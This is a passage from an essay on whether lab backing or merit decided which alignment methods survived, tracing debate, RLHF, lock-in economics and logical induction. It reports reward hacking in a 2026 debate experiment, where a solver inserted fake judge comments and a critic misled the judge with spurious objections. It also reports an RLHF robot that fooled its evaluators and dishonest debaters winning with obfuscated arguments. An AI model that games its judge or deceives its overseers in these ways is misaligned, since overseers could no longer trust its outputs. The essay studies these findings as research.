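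Wentworth acknowledges that the essay assumes the easy problems are mostly not the right ones, and it refers readers elsewhere for the reasons. This is an important gap, because selecting for easy work would do no harm if they were. A reviewer on LessWrong replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is "actually correct prioritization by tractability". On this view, Bob's results are some evidence that debate is a good idea, and a funder who ignored them would have even less evidence.

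How much evidence early results provide depends on how often good and bad approaches produce them. Suppose a fifth of all approaches are useful. If 60% of the useful ones and 40% of the others produce something visible within a few months, then visible progress raises the chance that an approach is useful from 20% to 27%, which is informative but far from decisive. But if the useful approaches are mostly the hard ones, and only 10% of them produce anything that quickly while the rate for the others stays at 40%, the same progress lowers the chance to 6%. Wentworth and the reviewer disagree, in effect, about which case describes alignment research, and neither has data.

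The same reviewer cited Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, who argued that in many fields bad incentives produce a great deal of poor work while a few people do good work anyway. If so, selection might distort what the field produces on average without eliminating the best formalisms. Wentworth's argument also supports the backing explanation less than it may seem to, because formalisms attract the backing through a property of their own, how soon a newcomer can get something out of them.

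### Ideas that suit the hardware

Hooker (2020) makes a similar argument about timing, and coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks were held back in this way for decades. Researchers invented backpropagation, the method for computing how each parameter affects a network's error, in 1963, and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. It looked unpromising because ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that deep networks need. Researchers then found that graphics chips, developed for video games, did those multiplications very well. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

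Compatibility with trained neural networks, one of the traits in the merit explanation, depends partly on the formalism and partly on the technology available when it appears. The KL penalty requires a second language model to compute a probability for each word, which modern chips do quickly. In 1995 there was no suitable language model to compare with, so the same formula would have been of little use.

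Hooker adds that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to depart from established ideas. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication. An alignment formalism that needs an unusual kind of computation could face the same difficulty, whatever its merits. But every laboratory buys similar chips, so the hardware lottery supports the timing explanation better than the claim that OpenAI's or DeepMind's choices decided which formalisms survived.

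### Increasing returns and lock-in

Backing matters more if a small early advantage grows. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a simple version with numbers. Users arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Some prefer A and some prefer B, but everyone also benefits from earlier adoptions. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, the values are:

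| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| To users who prefer A | 10 + *a*/10 | 8 + *b*/10 |
| To users who prefer B | 8 + *a*/10 | 10 + *b*/10 |

A user who prefers B will still choose A once 8 + *a*/10 exceeds 10 + *b*/10, which happens when A leads by more than 20 users. From then on everyone chooses A and its lead only grows, which economists call lock-in. If the two kinds of user are equally common and arrive in random order, the lead changes like the running score in a coin-tossing game. Lock-in to one technology or the other then takes about 440 arrivals on average, and nobody could have predicted the winner from the table.

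Arthur also showed how the worse technology could win. Suppose everyone values A at 10 + *a*/10 and B at 4 + 3*b*/10, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of people who have already adopted each. The first user would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so chooses A, and every later user has even more reason to do the same. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next user. If the first 90 people had all chosen B, B would have been worth 31.

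An urn illustrates how much can depend on chance even when nobody has any preferences. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The red share eventually settles, because one more ball makes little difference to a full urn, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Any particular sequence of *n* draws with *k* reds has probability

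$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}$$

because the number of balls of the drawn colour supplies the numerators, and the total, which grows from 2 to *n* + 1, supplies the denominators. There are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 1), which doesn't depend on *k*. After 100 draws, 95 reds are exactly as likely as 50. In the long run about one urn in five ends up with more than 90% of its balls in a single colour, and a person who saw only that urn might well start looking for the merits of red.

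But this result depends on the colours being equally good. If each red draw adds two red balls and each blue draw adds only one blue ball, the red share tends to 1 however the first draws turn out. The worse colour can win permanently only if popularity counts more than proportionally, for example if the chance of drawing a colour grows with the square of its number of balls. So early luck, such as which laboratory hired whom, could easily decide between two formalisms of similar merit, but keeping a clearly worse one ahead would take stronger feedback.

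Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, doubted that this often happens in real markets. If people can see that B would be better, somebody has a reason to move them to it. B's owner, for example, could sell it below cost to the first users and recover the money later. An inferior standard should therefore last only when switching would cost more than it gained, in which case keeping it is no mistake. According to Puffert, they argued that nobody had demonstrated lock-in to an error that people could have remedied. The favourite example was the QWERTY keyboard, supposedly much slower than the Dvorak layout of the 1930s. Liebowitz and Margolis found the experiments behind this claim dubious and cited ergonomic studies that found Dvorak to be at most 2% to 6% faster.

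Puffert argues that people usually can't foresee which technology will be better, so they settle on one before anyone knows enough to object. Most railways use a track gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because George Stephenson had used it on coal tramways near Newcastle, although engineers have generally favoured something wider. The gauge is still a result of that history, even if it may not be a correctable mistake.

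Alignment research resembles the railways in some ways. Nobody knows which methods will work on much more capable systems, and nobody owns a formalism, so no supplier stands to profit by subsidising the early users of a better one. A philanthropic funder could subsidise them, but few people make those decisions. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Unlike relaying track, however, switching between training methods is often easy. Developers who no longer wanted a KL penalty set its coefficient, β, to zero. Liebowitz and Margolis's objection also applies, because nobody has shown that an abandoned alignment formalism would have outperformed one now in use.

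### Debate's path through four organisations

Debate is the example that best supports the backing explanation. It has had well-funded supporters since 2018, and for most of that time its experimental results were weak.

Geoffrey Irving came to OpenAI in mid-2017 from Google Brain, where he had worked on machine learning for proving theorems. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government* that debate applied an intuition from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. The intuition is that someone with little computing power can sometimes check the work of someone with far more. According to Christiano, Irving wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, and was more convinced than others that language models were the right place to do this. Irving started the larger team whose RLHF project Christiano describes.

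Irving also hired Beth Barnes to test debate with people in place of machines. Two people argued about a physics problem before a judge who didn't know the answer. Barnes repeatedly found ways for the dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop them, until she found one she couldn't stop. Irving explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that the dishonest debater could make a long, complicated argument with an error that neither debater could find. The honest debater might suspect a flaw, but the other could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments, and Irving said there was still no good solution. The project might have ended there if it had faced a product deadline or a sceptical funder.

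Instead the idea moved with Irving. He left for DeepMind, where he led teams building language models, and later became chief scientist at AISI, whose alignment team ran the Alignment Project. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that in June 2026 researchers from that team and from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment, formed a non-profit called Sequent. After the launch, they learned that a formal-verification startup already had the name. They discussed this with the startup, and two weeks after the launch Irving announced that their organisation would be renamed Resolution.

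Four organisations supported debate over eight years, each while Irving worked there. Their support therefore doesn't amount to four independent endorsements, and it partly reflects his persistence and ability to attract employers. DeepMind is a partial exception, since its staff continued to work on debate after he left.

In 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant to date. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant has a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. It pays for researchers, AI models that help with mathematical reasoning, and small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs. A small part is for grants to other groups. Resolution's salaries are well above those at universities and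 non-profits, but it can't match the equity that frontier laboratories offer. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and is Resolution's only funder so far.

Resolution plans to spend the $160 million on a portfolio of approaches, "all of which could fail", and debate belongs to one of the five areas it lists. The others include singular learning theory, game theory and the study of what models know through their internal mechanisms. Under game theory, Resolution includes agent foundations, the research on idealised reasoning long associated with MIRI. Its directors will choose their own research within these areas. Resolution's founders stayed outside the large laboratories partly because they believe that safety research there has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They have an interest in saying so, but if they are right,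 laboratory backing reduces the range of formalisms that survive.

### Models that were too small

Debate's weak early results owed much to timing. In the discussion of his RLHF essay, Christiano wrote that he had expected debate and related methods to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, but was "off by about 2 orders of magnitude". Curie was a smaller member of the GPT-3 family, which outside estimates put at around 7 billion parameters, so the corrected size would be several hundred billion. Parameter counts are only a rough guide, since later training methods got more out of smaller models, but his estimate was still far too low.

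Christiano had also been too optimistic about timing. He had hoped to finish RLHF with language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of iterated amplification by about the end of that year, and later judged both schedules about 2.5 times too short. An attempt in mid-2017 with an older kind of language model hadn't looked promising enough to scale up.

These errors support the timing explanation because they mean that an idea's early results may not reflect its quality. If a reviewer had seen debate fail on small models in 2020 and concluded that it was a bad idea, that conclusion would have been based on the models' limitations. But supporters of nearly any formalism that has yet to work could make the same argument, and most of those formalisms will presumably never work at any scale. The argument becomes stronger only if a formalism's results improve as models improve.

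### Debate in 2026

Google DeepMind ran the most direct test. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, replaces the human judge of RLHF with a language model, and the model being trained tends to learn to fool that judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems correctly. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and received a reward equal to the fraction of eight judge votes in its favour. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge voted and received the remaining fraction as its reward. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

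Without a critic, the solver learned to cheat by inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward continued to rise. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is modest, but the steadier accuracy probably matters more, since developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

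Debate worked only with a word limit, which the original theory didn't include. In preliminary runs without one, the critic's texts grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate probably results in a fooled judge by default. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and others, in which debate training made a different model more accurate while its critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

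*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) left out the training and tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge tell right answers from wrong ones. It used programming and logic puzzles that a computer could check, and compared debate with consultancy, in which one model defends its answer unopposed. In three of five pairings of models, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. In the other two it made no measurable difference. The critics in those pairings were no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's argument without checking it.

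This fits the timing explanation fairly well, because the three successful pairings involved the most capable models. But there were only five pairings, so other differences between the models could explain the pattern. Elasky and colleagues also found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement and that rebuttals added nothing measurable. If one critique is enough, the benefit may come from ordinary criticism rather than from debate. Kenton and colleagues found that a further round helped only when they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words.

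The third experiment used human judges, as the 2018 proposal had intended. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite statements about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. The team chose judges so that roughly half began with the right general belief about the topic. After reading a debate, people picked the correct statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. A group that questioned a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because each question had two options, random guessing would score 50%. The debate group started well below that, so part of its improvement may be a drift back towards chance.

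In most settings, debate did not help AI judges as much as it helped human judges. When the team gave the AI judges no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. The study had 507 human participants across five experiments, so each comparison involved far fewer people.

### Whether backing kept debate alive

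Debate had a discouraging record between 2018 and 2026. In 2022, short debates failed to make judges significantly more accurate on reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, it helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and gave mixed results otherwise. A student who needed a thesis, or a small non-profit whose grant was about to expire, would have had good reason to try something else. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and AISI could wait for better results. Kenton's experiment also depended on a private dataset, a private training algorithm and full access to a large model, which few organisations outside the frontier laboratories could have supplied.

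But an idea doesn't need continuous support to survive. Debate had been described in print since 2018, and by 2026 anyone could test a version of it by paying for access to two language models. Carro's team came mostly from universities and research institutes in Argentina. Elasky and Nakasako worked at Palaestra Research, a small organization, though they had support from Coefficient Giving. Christiano found one criticism of his early work fairly compelling: most of the methods meant to follow RLHF worked poorly on GPT-3 and better on later models, so researchers could have waited and spent the time on approaches that worked at a smaller scale. By that reasoning, debate would have revived on its own, perhaps a year or two later than it did.

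Some findings from the lean years would have been harder to rediscover later. Barnes found the problem of obfuscated arguments by running many careful debates between people, and theorists have since designed new versions of the protocol to deal with it. A team that rediscovered debate in 2024 might not have known to look for it, and Irving has complained that most later oversight experiments were too underpowered to detect it.

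Institutional backing therefore probably made debate's revival earlier and better informed, while stronger models did more to make it possible. Backing has kept debate going as a research subject, but none of the 2026 experiments trained a model for release. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models can manage only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy declines, whereas people can argue for hours.

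## Whether learning from human preferences needed OpenAI and DeepMind to succeed

Debate has yet to reach a product, so RLHF is a better test of whether backing decides which formalisms companies use. Companies have trained some of the most popular AI products with RLHF, and academics had published similar methods years before OpenAI and DeepMind took an interest. Paul Christiano has also argued publicly about what would have happened without RLHF.

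### The Bradley-Terry reward model

The formula at the centre of RLHF dates from 1952. Christiano and colleagues applied it to pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds. Their network assigns a reward to each moment of a clip, and adding these up gives a total for the clip. If the two totals are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

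The probability depends only on the gap between the reward totals. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, and a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

The network learns by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. Suppose it gives clip 1 a total reward 1 higher than clip 2's. If the person picks clip 1, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the person picks clip 2, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with an adjustment 2.7 times as strong. The adjustments balance when people pick clip 1 about 73% of the time, so the rewards end up reflecting how consistently people choose. People also make careless mistakes even when one clip is obviously better, so Christiano's team assumed that one answer in ten was random, which caps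 the predicted probability at 95%.

Learning from human preferences requires only someone who can tell which of two things is better and a model that gradient descent can train. A small research group could have met both requirements long before 2017, and several came close.

### Preference learning before 2017

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a system in which a person watches a program act and presses one key to approve or another to disapprove. The program learns to predict these responses and takes whichever action it expects the person to approve of most. Nine people trained programs to play Tetris, and nineteen trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task didn't know how to program. By their third game, the Tetris programs cleared about 66 lines per game, while the best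 competing method had reached five. Some competing methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

TAMER used real human feedback eight years before OpenAI and DeepMind did. But its model of the trainer was a weighted sum of preset features, and it used only immediate approval. Trainers also gave approval or disapproval rather than comparisons.

A French team led by Riad Akrour used comparisons. The team was interested in robot swarms, for which it is hard to write a reward function or demonstrate the right behaviour. In its 2011 method, a robot shows an expert a new behaviour, the expert judges whether it beats the best one so far, and the robot revises its estimate of what the expert wants. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a way of choosing the most useful behaviour to show next. The team tested it on the car problem and on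 a simulated cancer treatment. After about 15 comparisons, APRIL performed as well as a method that started from an expert's demonstration.

But the expert in these tests was a program. In the cancer problem, for example, it preferred the treatment that ended with the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity. The team's estimate of the expert's preferences was also a weighted sum. The neural networks that chose the actions had only 37 and 397 adjustable parameters.

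Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, proposed asking about short snippets of behaviour, because people can judge these more easily than whole attempts. Most of their snippets were ten steps long. They too used an automated expert, which knew a good solution in advance and preferred whichever snippet was closer to it, and they did not test the method with people.

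*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) described the field at about the time the large laboratories entered it. Nearly all the methods had been tested only on toy problems, with preferences calculated from a numerical score, and 5 to 40 preferences were typically enough. Among the more ambitious projects, one taught a real robot arm to hand a bottle to people who were sitting, walking or running. Another learned to evaluate chess positions from experts' notes on published games, but its best results took 2.12 million preferences and relied on just 15 preset features. The survey concluded that existing methods needed either a great many preferences or carefully designed features, and that human labour was usually expensive.

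These researchers had some backing. American and European public funders paid for much of the work, and Wilson's paper appeared at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. But they lacked large-scale computing, a product and, until about 2015, reinforcement learning algorithms that could train deep networks on difficult tasks. Wirth and colleagues recommended borrowing from deep reinforcement learning to handle more complex behaviour. If that recommendation was in the survey they submitted in December 2016, specialists outside the large laboratories had already identified the next step. But they may have added it when they revised the survey in November 2017, after reading Christiano's paper.

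### What OpenAI and DeepMind added in 2017

Christiano and colleagues took their basic approach from Akrour and their way of asking questions from Wilson. They used deep networks to choose actions and predict preferences, and hired people to make the comparisons. A 2019 survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describes their work as making earlier preference methods compatible with deep reinforcement learning.

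The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. For most tasks, contractors read one or two sentences about the goal and then compared pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, but in the driving game Enduro it beat an agent trained on the game's own score, because people gave it credit for getting closer to the cars it had to pass. Each result with real human feedback came from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

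The method could also teach behaviour for which no score existed. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. The comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated practice. A reward function that the team spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip. Another robot learned to place its hand between the camera and an object, which misled its evaluators into thinking it was holding the object.

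People had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score, so it kept rallies going indefinitely. The method therefore needed contractors available while the agent trained, which is harder to arrange than buying a dataset.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. These figures leave out six researchers' salaries and all the failed attempts, but a university group could have paid for a hundred such runs. A lack of money therefore doesn't explain why nobody had run such experiments earlier.

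Timing explains more of the method's success than institutional backing does. In Christiano's June 2017 paper, the Atari agents used a 2016 algorithm from DeepMind, and the robots used John Schulman's trust-region method from 2015. Anyone could read about both algorithms, so the paper appeared soon after the work became possible. However, DeepMind had helped create this favourable timing by developing one of the algorithms.

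The laboratories also worried less about the number of comparisons. Akrour's group had tried to keep it as low as possible. Christiano's group collected about a hundred times as many, but used such short clips that this took less than ten times as much human time. Wirth and colleagues still counted the number of preferences as a drawback of the deep-network approach. A university group could have made the same choice as Christiano's, but it would have had to question the assumption, shared by most of its colleagues, that comparisons should be kept to a minimum.

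### From video clips to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many in alignment, thought it was impractical to train on expensive human evaluations. He had thought of using feedback generated by a program, as Akrour and Wilson had done. His manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, convinced him that an experiment with real people would be more persuasive.

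The move to language was slower. The unpromising prototype of mid-2017 used an LSTM, a kind of language model that transformers later replaced. The 2019 project by Ziegler and colleagues had uneven results. With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue a story in a more positive or more descriptive style, and people preferred its text to the original model's about 86% of the time. For summaries, the training produced what the team called "smart copiers", which mostly copied whole sentences from the article. People preferred these summaries to human-written reference summaries, but not to the article's first three sentences.

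The feedback was noisy. Ziegler's team and its contractors agreed on the best of four summaries 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Team members agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. A manager who needed a product soon might well have stopped the work at that point.

OpenAI continued the work with a follow-up project in 2020, which improved the summaries until the method seemed ready for production. Some of the team then began applying it to OpenAI's products, in work that Ryan Lowe came to lead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the result, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned from labellers' comparisons of answers to prompts that customers had typed into earlier versions of the model. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, in November 2022.

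By this stage institutional backing had become much more important. Few universities could have paid to run the equivalent of an Atari experiment on a model the size of GPT-3, and none had thousands of customers supplying realistic prompts, as OpenAI did through its existing product. Those prompts helped improve the method that made OpenAI's next product successful.

### Christiano and Habryka on what would have happened otherwise

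Christiano published his recollections about two months after ChatGPT's release, partly to answer the charge that RLHF had hastened dangerous AI. He argued that it had made little commercial difference so far and that others would have developed it anyway. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed at length in the comments.

Habryka thought that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's effect was comparable to about $10 billion of investment in AI. He argued that if RLHF had been inevitable, another capabilities-focused lab should have built it in the year and a half between the two releases. Only Anthropic had, and he excluded it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. He also recalled that people had defended work on RLHF by saying it probably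 wouldn't happen without them.

Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually, and that doing it early let researchers start sooner on the problems it left unsolved. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Christiano thought that in the most likely world without RLHF, "other hackier alternatives work just as well". Habryka was not convinced by the example of Schulman, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have agreed not to work on RLHF if someone had made a strong enough case against it.

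They also disagreed about how good the alternatives were. Christiano thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had about the same impact, because ChatGPT was free and easy to use and most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. Habryka expected imitation to give developers much less control, particularly when trying to stop a chatbot from saying things it shouldn't.

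The best available comparison was between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained 002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and trained 003 against a reward model. Christiano considered the difference between them real but modest. One commenter, who used the models most days, had noticed a much larger improvement between the original GPT-3 and 002. Another had tested 002 on dialogue and found ChatGPT clearly better. The comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the models. It also can't show what would have happened without human feedback, because 002 had learned from human ratings too, through one of the cruder methods Christiano had in mind.

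A few weeks later Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that was sometimes hostile to its users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that imitation could not produce a viable product. Another commenter blamed poor training in general, pointing out that Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither used RLHF. Sydney is weak evidence for either side, because it is only one chatbot and the claims about its training were guesses.

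Christiano and Habryka mostly stopped disagreeing about money once Christiano learned that Habryka was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200–500 billion. They still disagreed about history, where Christiano said he tended to think fundamentals mattered more, while Habryka tended to see events as contingent and random. Christiano was in effect defending the trait explanation in a case where he was himself the backer who could have been absent.

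### Who else adopted it

Habryka said that RLHF teams at organisations not closely connected with Christiano's work or opinions would change his mind. Christiano didn't propose a test, but his view implies that laboratories that needed RLHF should either have adopted it or done about as well with something cruder. A company that clearly needed RLHF, had nothing as good and never tried it would be evidence against that view.

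The period before ChatGPT mostly supports Habryka. DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, but DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving was one of Sparrow's authors. Anthropic's founders included Amodei. Google had its own large language models and more money and staff than either OpenAI or Anthropic, but it did not use RLHF to train LaMDA, which it announced in 2021.

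But LaMDA also gives Christiano some support. Google had paid people to rate the model's replies and trained it to predict those ratings. Before answering, LaMDA generated several candidate replies, discarded those it predicted to be unsafe and ranked the rest by predicted quality. It therefore used a learned model of human judgment to choose among outputs, without reinforcement learning. Google had developed a cruder method related to RLHF largely independently, but hadn't turned it into a successful product.

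Academic groups had come closer to RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues cite experiments from 2018 that used human ratings to train translation systems, and work by Natasha Jaques and others on learning from people's implicit reactions in conversation. They also describe a concurrent project in which Böhm and others learned a reward function from human evaluations of summaries and then optimised it with reinforcement learning. The two projects applied nearly the same method to the same kind of task, though OpenAI's was larger. Even if OpenAI had cancelled its language project, researchers could still have read about RLHF for summaries by the end of 2019. However, some of these groups may have borrowed from the 2017 paper, so their work doesn't show what would have happened without it.

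RLHF spread quickly after ChatGPT's release. Meta released Llama 2, trained with RLHF, in July 2023, less than eight months later. Read literally, this is the evidence Habryka asked for, but Meta had just watched a competitor succeed with the method, so it doesn't show whether Meta would have developed RLHF unprompted. It does show that RLHF didn't depend on skills or equipment that only OpenAI and its offshoots had, since a wealthy company could reproduce it quickly once it wanted to.

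### Preference models in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since replaced several parts of the 2017 method. Direct preference optimisation, which researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2023, keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but drops the reinforcement learning algorithm, which made preference training much simpler for groups with small budgets. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) cites other variants from around the same time, including RRHF, which trains on ranked responses, and Safe RLHF.

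Some developers have also switched to AI feedback, as in the debate experiment with Gemini models. Christiano wrote in 2023 that his team had discussed early on that models might eventually predict people's judgments so well that nobody would need to collect new ones. With AI feedback, people no longer compare each pair of answers, but they still influence the system because they write the judge's instructions and developers usually train the judge partly on human preferences.

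Many training recipes from 2025 and 2026 use no preferences for mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answers. Rewards based on such checks have taken over much of the reinforcement learning used to improve models' reasoning. Preference models remain useful for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable. They are used for a narrower range of tasks than in 2022, when OpenAI applied RLHF to nearly everything its customers asked for.

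These changes are hard to reconcile with a strong form of lock-in. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had invested heavily in reward models trained on human comparisons and could have kept using only these. Developers nevertheless moved to other signals where they were cheaper or more reliable, and a university group supplied one of the most popular replacements. The oldest component, the formula from 1952, has lasted best.

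### A different date or a different winner

There is good evidence that backing changed the date, at least for products. OpenAI employed people who believed in RLHF when most of their colleagues didn't, and it kept them on the problem through a failed prototype and some unimpressive summaries. It then had the models, labellers and customers to turn their work into a product. Without OpenAI and DeepMind, the research might have arrived only a year or two later, since the ingredients were public and Böhm's group was working on summaries by 2019. The delay to a successful chatbot is much harder to estimate. Google's failure to build one with LaMDA suggests it could have been several years, though competition or a change of management might have shortened it.

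If backing changed the winner, there must be a rival that would otherwise have taken RLHF's place. One candidate is asking people for scores instead of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues tested this by giving their network the true total reward for each clip instead of a comparison. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither was consistently better. Ziegler's team found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent numerical ratings. Both methods had the same laboratories and resources behind them in these tests, so a difference in backing can't explain the results.

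Imitation is a stronger candidate, and it also had OpenAI's support. The versions of InstructGPT first used to collect customers' prompts had learned only from demonstrations. OpenAI then trained InstructGPT with RLHF, went back to imitation of highly rated answers for text-davinci-002, and returned to RLHF for text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT. It probably wouldn't have switched back and forth if it had thought either method was hopeless. RLHF seems to have won on its merits, but by a modest margin, and a different team might have stayed with imitation for longer.

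Both of these rivals also rely on people to show or judge what a good answer is. Formalisms that work differently, such as the quantilizer, never had a comparable trial anywhere, so the history of RLHF can't show that they would have lost. It does suggest that if neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had worked on human preferences, companies that wanted a helpful chatbot would still have needed to find out which answers people liked. They would most likely have begun by ranking candidate replies, as Google did, or by imitating the best-rated ones, and added reinforcement learning later if it improved the product.

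## Strong mathematics that had no large laboratory behind it

RLHF succeeded with two large laboratories behind it. To show that such backing decides which formalisms survive, one would also need an example of a formalism that was good enough to succeed but failed for lack of support. The most likely candidates in alignment research are logical induction, infra-Bayesianism and singular learning theory. They contain serious mathematics and were developed outside the large laboratories, and companies train their models without them.

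The work may have had no funding, or mainstream researchers may never have seen it. Its inventors may have had no engineers and no second team to build on it. Or the people who build AI systems may have no use for it yet, in which case money and publicity would have made little difference.

### What logical induction proves

A logical inductor sets prices on mathematical statements so that no efficient trader with limited risk can make unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues derived a surprising amount from this one condition. Suppose the price of some statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 forever. A trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents a share each time, so the condition rules this out and every price must eventually settle. Similar arguments show that a logical inductor will assign about 10% probability to a distant digit of π being a 7,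 if digits that far out are hard to predict. It also learns accurate probabilities about its own current beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

The algorithm that achieves this is far too slow to use. Each day it takes another strategy from a numbered list of every efficient trading strategy, adds it to an imaginary trading firm, and looks for prices at which the whole firm makes almost nothing. Strategies further down the list have exponentially less weight in the firm. So even if the thousandth strategy never risks more than a dollar, the proof caps its winnings only at a sum above $10³⁰¹, and the prices needn't reflect the patterns it exploits until it has won roughly that much.

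A better implementation could help, but only to a limited extent. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that no computer program can calculate in advance how long a logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of a provable statement. Anyone who had such a program could use it to decide which statements are provable, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do that. Andrew Critch, one of logical induction's inventors, and David Krueger add in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

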